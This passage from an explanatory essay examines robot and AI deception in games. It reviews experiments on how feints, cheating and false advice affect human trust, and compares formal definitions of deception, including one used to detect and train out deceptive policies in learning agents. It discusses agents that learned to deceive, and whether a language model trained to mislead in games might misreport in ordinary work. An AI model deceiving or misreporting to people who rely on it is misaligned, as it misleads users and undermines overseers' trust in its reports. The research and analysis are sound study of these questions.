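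Cheating lowered the person's intelligence rating slightly but raised the robot's, and this contrast was significant. Ullman and colleagues think viewers may have compared each player with a typical member of its kind. Cheating is unusual for a robot, so it may have seemed clever.

### Why accepted deception can still lower trust

Cheating lowered trustworthiness ratings by 3.50 points for the person and 3.27 for the robot, so the robot lost nearly as much trust as the person despite seeming clever. But the Battleship players broke a rule, whereas many games allow feints. The bottle game is a better test of whether people can accept deception as skill and still lose trust in the deceiver.

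After the deceptive round, the 12 players rated the robot significantly higher as an adversary and significantly lower for trustworthiness. They also rated it as more engaging, but that increase was no longer significant after a correction for testing several ratings. One player who thought the deception was intentional still trusted the robot because it had not broken any rules. Others agreed that it had followed the rules but said they now knew it could trick them.

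Players who trusted the robot less after it deceived them were not necessarily condemning it. Someone who has just learned that the robot's first movement may point to the wrong bottle should rely on that movement less. She is correcting her earlier overtrust, and she can still admire a good move. A fall in trust becomes a problem when it spreads to tasks in which the robot has no reason to deceive.

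A larger experiment found the same trade-off outside a competitive game. For *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) built a robot arm that copied ice cream sellers who repeatedly offer a customer a cone and pull it away. They told participants only that a robot would hand them something. Each participant received the cone directly in one trial and after five tricks in another, and 90 of the 91 provided usable data.

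The robot's tricks greatly increased people's pleasure and engagement, and slightly increased their ratings of its competence. But the tricks also lowered ratings of its reliability, ethics, transparency and benevolence, and made people feel less safe. The longest routine lasted four times as long as the shortest, but ratings of the two did not differ significantly. People may have felt less safe partly because a rod swung quickly near their hands, which did not happen with the honest robot.

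People's responses may depend as much on the robot's apparent role as on the trick itself. In *Scammed By Robots*, a 2025 experiment by Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel, 48 people bet chocolate coins on which of three face-down cards was the ace. One robot, the Dealer, appeared to shuffle the cards and played against the participant. Another, the Advisor, recommended a card. For half of the participants, the Advisor was right in all ten rounds. For the others, it was right nine times and then wrong in a final double-or-nothing round, after which both robots made the same celebratory movement.

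Of the 24 people who received the wrong advice, 18 talked about the robots' intentions in interviews, and 16 of those believed that the robots had worked together to deceive them. One said that the Advisor "kind of back-stabbed me". The group given wrong advice rated the Advisor as less competent than the other group did, which is the opposite of the Yale result for a cheating robot. They also reported more negative attitudes to robots in general.

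These participants had lost their winnings and seen the robots celebrate, while the comparison group had not, so the experiment can't show how much of the reaction came from perceived deception. A third group could have received the same wrong advice and suffered the same loss without seeing the robots celebrate together. The contrast with Milan still makes sense, because the Milan players knew that the robot was their opponent, whereas the Advisor seemed to be on the participant's side. People who thought the Advisor had cheated them had therefore misjudged its loyalties as well as the card.

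The study of robot lies that Brewer Gillham described is consistent with this. Its participants disapproved most of robots that hid an ability or internal state, according to Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*. Hiding an allegiance is slightly different, but in both cases the person misunderstands what she is dealing with.

In *A Deceptive Robot Referee in a Multiplayer Gaming Environment* (2011), Vazquez, May and colleagues tested a robot referee that secretly adjusted who won each round. They hoped that keeping the totals balanced would make people play for longer. When the researchers told the players afterwards, some liked the idea, while others lost interest, mostly because they thought it unfair. Overall, players were more willing to accept lying by this robot than by robots in general.

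### Short games and small prizes

These reactions come from brief encounters with little to lose:

| Experiment | What people did | Contact with deception | What they could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Oliveira and colleagues | Defended towers | One game of about 90 seconds | A win |
| Dragan and colleagues | Grabbed a bottle | One deceptive round after two practice rounds | Points |
| Ullman and colleagues | Watched videos | One video of cheating | A fixed payment of 50 cents |
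| Kim and colleagues | Took a cone | One series of tricks | No payment |
| Heimann Saadon and colleagues | Bet on cards | One wrong recommendation | Chocolate coins |

A player who loses a tower in the Milan game has little reason to resent it, but she might react differently to a robot that won money from her by feinting. Still, people can feel betrayed even when the stakes are small, as many of the card players did when they were betting chocolate.

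None of these experiments followed people over days or weeks. Heimann Saadon and colleagues acknowledge that the change in attitudes may have been temporary, and Kim and colleagues expect that repeated tricks could become less entertaining or damage trust more. The bottle game had only 12 players, too few to estimate precisely how far trust falls.

People's starting expectations could also change the results. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes an experiment in which people cooperated less in all five games when they knew that ChatGPT was making the other player's decisions. They expected it to be selfish, and their caution lost both sides money. A paper quoted in Schneier on Security's *Human Trust of AI Agents* reports in its title that people expect rationality and cooperation from language models in strategic games. Neither experiment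 tested deception, but people who already expect a machine to betray them have less trust to lose if it deceives them.

Most of the evidence on trust also consists of ratings, which may not predict what people do. In Dragan's six-round test, people's guesses showed that they stopped following a robot that always pointed to the false goal but kept following one that was sometimes honest. A similar test could measure whether distrust spreads beyond the game. After losing to a robot's feints, a player could do an ordinary task with the same robot as her assistant while researchers count how often she takes its advice. A second group would first lose equally often to an honest robot, so any difference would come from the deception rather than from losing.

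## When a misleading message counts as deception

Suppose a robot and a person play the competitive card game with an even deck, and both understand the payoffs. The robot knowingly makes false statements at random in half of the rounds, and the person ignores what it says. She guesses wrong half of the time, and the robot gains whenever she does, but she would be wrong just as often if it said nothing. Whether the robot has deceived her depends on the definition of deception, and researchers who study such games have used at least four.

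Three other versions of the game show the differences. In the first, a credulous receiver thinks the colour the robot names is 80% likely and guesses it, so the robot always lies. In the second, a suspicious receiver thinks the named colour is only 20% likely and guesses the other one, so the robot always tells the truth. In the third, the deck is 70% red, the robot tells the truth in 60% of rounds, chosen at random, and the receiver guesses red every time.

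### A false message that benefits the sender

Wagner defined deception as a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator, and used this definition for both the hide-and-seek robots and the card game. The definition comes from a 1988 paper by Bond and Robinson. It includes camouflage, which is not a lie because it involves no statement.

By this definition, the robot deceives the credulous receiver, since each lie wins it 10 points. If the deck is even and the receiver ignores the robot, lies and true statements both win it 10 points half of the time and lose it 10 the other half. Lying doesn't tend to benefit the robot, so it isn't deceiving her, even in rounds where she guesses wrong after a lie. The same is true with the 70% red deck, where she names red whatever the robot says.

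The suspicious receiver loses every round, but the robot's statements to her are true, so they are not deceptive either. One of Wagner's examples is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the message be false. A man accused of stealing one item might truthfully deny it while hiding that he stole another. Wagner calls this half-truth a deceptive lie if it serves the speaker, although he defines a lie as a false statement.

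### A belief further from the truth

Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, separates lying from deception. A message is a lie if its accepted meaning excludes the true state, whether or not anyone believes it or the speaker hopes to mislead. Sobel cites an experiment by Coleman and Kay that gives this definition some support. They asked people to judge eight stories that varied in whether a statement was false, whether the speaker thought it was false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. The speaker's belief had the most effect on whether people called the statement a lie.

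Deception, for Sobel, depends on what the receiver comes to believe. Let μ(x | m) be the probability she gives to state x after message m. If the true state is t, message m is deceptive when the sender could have sent another message n, with μ(t | n) above zero, such that

μ(· | m) = p · μ(· | n) + (1 − p) · ρ,

where p is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a belief that gives the true state no chance at all. In other words, m leaves her with a diluted version of the belief that n would have given her, and the rest of the weight goes to false states. With only two colours, this means that a message is deceptive if the other word would have led her to give the true colour a higher probability.

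If the card is red and the robot says "black" to the credulous receiver, she gives red a 20% chance. She would have given it 80% if the robot had said "red", so the lie is deceptive. The suspicious receiver gives red a 20% chance after "red" and 80% after "black", so a true "red" deceives her. The receiver who ignores the robot gives red a 50% chance after either word, so none of the messages deceives her, even though half of them are lies. Sobel likewise finds no deception in the equilibrium of the zero-sum game in Crawford's study of lying, where the receiver ignores the sender's announcement.

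The 70% red deck gives a different result. As calculated earlier, the receiver gives red a 78% chance after hearing "red" and 61% after hearing "black". If the card is red and the robot says "black", the message is deceptive because her belief is further from the truth than it would have been after "red". Sobel calls a message damaging if another one would have led the receiver to a choice that was better for her. The robot's lies about this deck are deceptive but not damaging, because she names red whichever message she hears.

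Sobel compares each message with the others the sender could have sent. A student who drew a 4 and reported "4 or 10" told the truth, but the report was deceptive if "4" would have made the receiver certain of the number. One could instead compare the receiver's beliefs before and after the message, much as Mitri did when she asked whether robots would be better off without a signal. Sobel rejects this comparison because a message could then count as deceptive without influencing anyone, and because a sender might have no way to avoid deceiving.

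Sobel's formal definition of deception includes neither intention nor benefit. A doctor who withholds the details of a terminal diagnosis to spare a patient pain may deceive her under this definition.

### An incentive to deceive at equilibrium

In their 2022 paper, Ward and colleagues avoid beliefs and look only at what the receiver does. They define an incentive to deceive, which can exist only when the two players' policies form an equilibrium. It has three conditions:

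- There is a policy for the sender that is not a best response to the receiver's behaviour. If the sender adopted it and the receiver then responded as well as she could, she would act differently from how she acts at the equilibrium.
- The sender would lose this influence if the receiver could see the hidden fact for herself.
- At the equilibrium, the receiver acts differently from how she would act if she could see the fact.

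In the babbling equilibrium with an even deck, the receiver ignores the robot's messages. The messages also carry no penalty or reward of their own, so the robot averages zero whether it always lies, always tells the truth or mixes the two. Every policy is therefore a best response. The first condition requires a policy that is not a best response, so it fails, and the robot has no incentive to deceive.

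The last condition alone would have given the opposite answer, because the receiver would always be right if she could see the card, and she is now right half of the time. The result does not depend on how often the robot lies, and would be the same if it lied in every round. It also does not depend on the deck being evenly split. In the fully opposed game with two colours, messages cannot change the receiver's guesses at any equilibrium, so there is never an incentive to deceive under this definition.

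A small change to the payoffs reverses this conclusion. Suppose the robot loses a tenth of a point whenever it says "black". It now says "red" every time, and the receiver still ignores it. Telling the truth is no longer a best response, because half of the cards are black and the robot would lose a twentieth of a point per round on average. If it told the truth anyway, a receiver who responded well would always guess right. All three conditions now hold, and the robot has an incentive to deceive, even though the receiver knows as much about the card as before.

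Ward and colleagues give a similar example. An AI knows whether a diamond is in a vault, and a human has to guess. The AI earns a point for giving the location in coordinates too precise for the human to understand, and nothing for plainly saying whether the diamond is there. It therefore always gives the coordinates, and the human learns nothing. Under the definition, the AI has an incentive to deceive the human and the card robot does not, even though only the robot gains from the other player's mistakes.

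The result for the card game is defensible, because no lie can improve the robot's score against a receiver who ignores it. But it shows little about how the robot would treat anyone else. The definition covers only equilibria, and the robot's policy and the credulous receiver's do not form one, because she would do better to disbelieve the robot. The definition thus excludes the clearest case of deception in the game. A finding that a robot has no incentive to deceive at equilibrium is therefore no evidence that it would be honest with people who believe it.

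### Belief and intention

Ward and colleagues ended the 2022 paper by suggesting that a later definition could distinguish intentional deception from misleading someone as a side effect. Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli gave such a definition in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) restate it in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*: a sender deceives a receiver about a proposition if the sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision, the receiver falsely believes the proposition, and the sender does not believe it.

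The definition describes belief and intention in terms of behaviour, so it can apply to a machine without any claim about the machine's inner life. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as it would after observing that the proposition was true, and would act differently after observing that it was false. An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is reason enough to choose its policy over some alternative, which it would accept if the outcome were certain to happen anyway.

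Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. A defender has a 90% chance of being strong and is otherwise weak, and only it knows which. It can hold its position or retreat. The opponent sees this choice and wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for doing what suits its type, which is holding if strong and retreating if weak. At equilibrium, the defender always holds, and the opponent attacks only if it retreats. A weak defender therefore gets 2 points by holding, but would get only 1 by retreating. It would retreat if it were sure not to be attacked, so it holds to prevent an attack. The opponent then acts as though the defender were strong. This is deception at equilibrium, even though the opponent knows that one defender in ten is weak.

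In the card game, suppose the card is red and the robot says "black" to the credulous receiver. She guesses black, as she would if she had seen a black card, so she has a false belief. The robot does not share that belief, because it would have said "red" if the card had been black. It prefers lying to telling the truth only because of her guess, so it intends the guess. All the conditions hold, and they don't require the receiver to play well. Sahbane and colleagues' program for detecting deception takes the receiver's policy as an input, so an experimenter could enter a credulous one.

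A receiver who ignores the robot and guesses at random will sometimes name the wrong colour. The behavioural test then counts her as having a false belief, which seems odd for a random guess. But the robot has not deceived her. It did not cause her guess, and the guess gives it no reason to prefer one policy to another, so the condition on intention is not met.

Whether a message counts as deceptive can depend on which alternative policy it is compared with. For example, a robot might prefer telling a suspicious receiver the truth to lying because the truth makes her guess wrong. Its honesty is deceptive compared with lying. But if the experimenter uses honesty as the safe alternative, the two policies are identical, and the comparison does not reveal the deception.

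| Situation | False and beneficial | Further from the truth | Incentive at equilibrium | Belief and intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even deck, half of the messages false, receiver ignores them | No | No | No | No |
| Credulous receiver, robot always lies | Yes | Yes | Does not apply | Yes |
| Suspicious receiver, robot tells the truth | No | Yes | Does not apply | Depends on the alternative |
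| 70% red deck, robot lies in 40% of rounds, receiver always names red | No | Yes, for the lies | No | No |

Under all four definitions, the robot in the opening example deceives nobody. This agreement covers fewer cases than it seems to, because the receiver in the example both expects lies and ignores the messages entirely.

### Whether an expected lie can deceive

Zack Davis's online essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* takes the argument further. In a sender-receiver game, a signal's meaning is how it changes the receiver's probabilities, which depends on when senders use it. If an adult says "dog" while pointing at a dog four times out of five and at a tree the fifth time, a child could conclude that the adult lies one time in five. She could equally conclude that "dog" means "probably a dog, possibly a tree", in which case the adult never says anything false.

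Davis's main example is a firefly looking for a mate. An area contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and nothing otherwise. At first only mates flash, so a flash makes the firefly certain it has found one. Then a predator evolves that copies the flash. When the predator flashes, the firefly's estimate that a predator is present falls from 1/6 to zero, and the predator eats the firefly. Davis provisionally counts a signal as deceptive if it benefits the sender and lowers the probability that the receiver gives to the true state, so the predator's flash qualifies.

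Over many generations, the fireflies adapt and come to treat a flash as a 2/3 chance of a mate and a 1/3 chance of a predator. When a predator flashes, the firefly's estimate that a predator is present rises from 1/6 to 1/3, which is the right direction. By the provisional definition, the predator has stopped deceiving, even though it behaves as it did before and still eats fireflies.

One reply is that the definition uses the wrong probability. As a reader of the essay points out, the flash also raises the firefly's estimate of a mate from 1/3 to 2/3, which is what draws it in. In the reader's cleaner example, a seeker wants an object that is equally likely to lie north, south, east or west. Two thirds of the witnesses are helpful, and the rest want to hinder the search. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker now gives north a probability of 1/3, up from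 1/4, but gives south 2/3, and so walks the wrong way.

Sobel's definition gives the right verdict on the seeker, because it compares "south" with "north", which would have given the true direction a probability of 2/3. The firefly is a harder case. If every predator flashes, darkness rules predators out, so no other signal would have made the firefly give a predator a higher probability, and the flash is not deceptive. But if the possible states are simply "mate" and "no mate", the flash is deceptive, because darkness would have made the firefly certain that there was no mate. The verdict therefore depends on how the theorist divides up the states. This problem doesn't arise in the card game, which has only two colours.

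Another reader imagines that out of every 100 people, 49 are good and say so, 49 are evil and admit it, and two are evil but claim to be good. If a stranger says he is good, the chance that he is rises from 49% to 96%. An evil liar therefore gains almost all the trust he wanted, even though everyone knows that liars exist. Someone objects that strategic evil people would all lie, which would make the claim uninformative, as in the babbling equilibrium. But many people in experiments refuse to lie for money, so a mixed population is realistic, and its honest speakers make it possible for the liars to deceive.

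Davis instead accepts a solution from Brian Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett, who define a signal's meaning by the situations in which sender and receiver have a common interest. Fireflies use the flash to find mates, so it means "mate here". A predator that uses it sends a false message, however well the fireflies have adapted. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis also give an account of meaning under which a mimic misleads the receiver. In an earlier paper that Davis quotes, they had denied that the predator's signal was deceptive.

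In the card game where the players' interests are fully opposed, they have no common interest that could give the word "red" its meaning. The word gets its meaning from people using it cooperatively everywhere else. That is enough to make the robot's statement a lie, but it deceives the receiver only if she lets it influence her.

A second game from Sahbane and colleagues shows that a receiver can expect lies, respond as well as possible and still be misled. The hidden fact is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. In 90% of rounds the sender gains most when the receiver bets on the right number, and in the other 10% it gains most when she bets on the next number up. The sender tells the truth in the first kind of round and lies in the second. The receiver knows this but can't tell the rounds apart, so her best strategy is to follow every message, which makes her right 90% of the time. Each lie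 deceives her under the 2023 definition, because the sender lies to make her bet on the wrong number, and she does. Each lie is also damaging in Sobel's sense, since the truth would have led her to the right number. But it does not meet his definition of deception, because it rules out a wrong number that the truth would have left possible, so her belief is not just a diluted version of the one the truth would have given her.

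An ordinary learning sender found this deceptive policy. Sahbane and colleagues then trained a sender with a check that rejected any policy that was deceptive under the 2023 definition, and that sender learned to report the true number. The check tests every possible state of the game, which is feasible because there are so few.

Expecting lies protects a receiver only if she stops relying on the messages, and she has reason to do that only when her interests and the sender's conflict enough. Regulators face a related problem with advertising, where buyers expect some exaggeration. According to Sobel, the US Federal Trade Commission treats a practice as deceptive if it would mislead a consumer who acts reasonably and makes a material difference to her. Sobel notes that a reasonable receiver could be one who takes claims literally or one who is fully rational. If the commission assumed full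 rationality, the credulous guesser in the card game would get no protection.

Definitions of deception that ignore the sender's intentions can be too broad. Skyrms's definition relies on a signal's effects instead of the sender's aims, and Martínez finds in *Deception as Cooperation* that it classifies some perfectly cooperative signals as deceptive.

### Bluffing within agreed rules

Another objection is that the robot does deceive some of its opponents, but that this doesn't matter. Poker players have no grounds to complain about a bluff, because they accepted rules that allow it. Lying about a card seems no worse if both players know that the game permits it. On Sobel's reading, Augustine went further and did not count false statements made in jest as lies, though they are lies by Sobel's own definition.

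Bluffing can be deceptive in Sobel's sense even when the opponent knows exactly how often the player bluffs. Suppose a poker player has strong and weak hands equally often, bets on every strong hand and bets on a third of the weak ones. After a bet, an opponent who knows this thinks there is a 25% chance that the hand is weak. If the player had not bet, the opponent would have been certain that it was weak. A bet on a weak hand therefore deceives her, but her agreement to play excuses it.

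A player's consent to a game covers only what she knew about. The researchers in Milan did not tell players that the robot might feint, and the people who bet on cards had no reason to think that the robot advising them might be working for the dealer. An experimenter who wants to rely on players' consent has to tell them that false statements are allowed.

Even full consent to being misled applies only within the game. A machine that has learned to mislead there may also mislead people who never agreed to it. How likely this is depends on how the machine works. The sender in Calvano's experiment stores scores for the messages of one game, so it has learned nothing it could use elsewhere. Wagner's robot chooses statements from a table of payoffs that doesn't include whether the other person consented, so it would lie to a patient just as it would to a player if the payoffs were the same.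 A designer could penalise false statements everywhere except in agreed games, but the robot would then have to recognise which situations were games.

Language models are harder to predict. They use the same words and network for games and ordinary work, so training in one could affect the other. A model could also learn that false statements are acceptable only when the prompt describes a game.

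The evidence described so far shows that such a tendency can be learned, but not that it carries over to other settings. Ward and colleagues cite a negotiation agent, built by Mike Lewis and colleagues, that learned to deceive by playing against itself without being designed to, but it learned this within the negotiation game. None of the experiments with cards, circles, coin tosses or pictures took a sender that had learned to mislead in a game and tested it in a setting where nobody had agreed to play.

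In a direct test, researchers would train two copies of the same language model in the same guessing game, rewarding one for the receiver's mistakes and the other for the receiver's correct guesses. Both copies would then do an ordinary job, such as reporting stock levels to a manager who expects accurate figures, in which a false report would sometimes improve their score. If the first copy misreported more often, the training would be the likely cause. If both misreported equally often, that would be evidence against the training's effects carrying over from that game to that job, though a job more like the game might give a different result.
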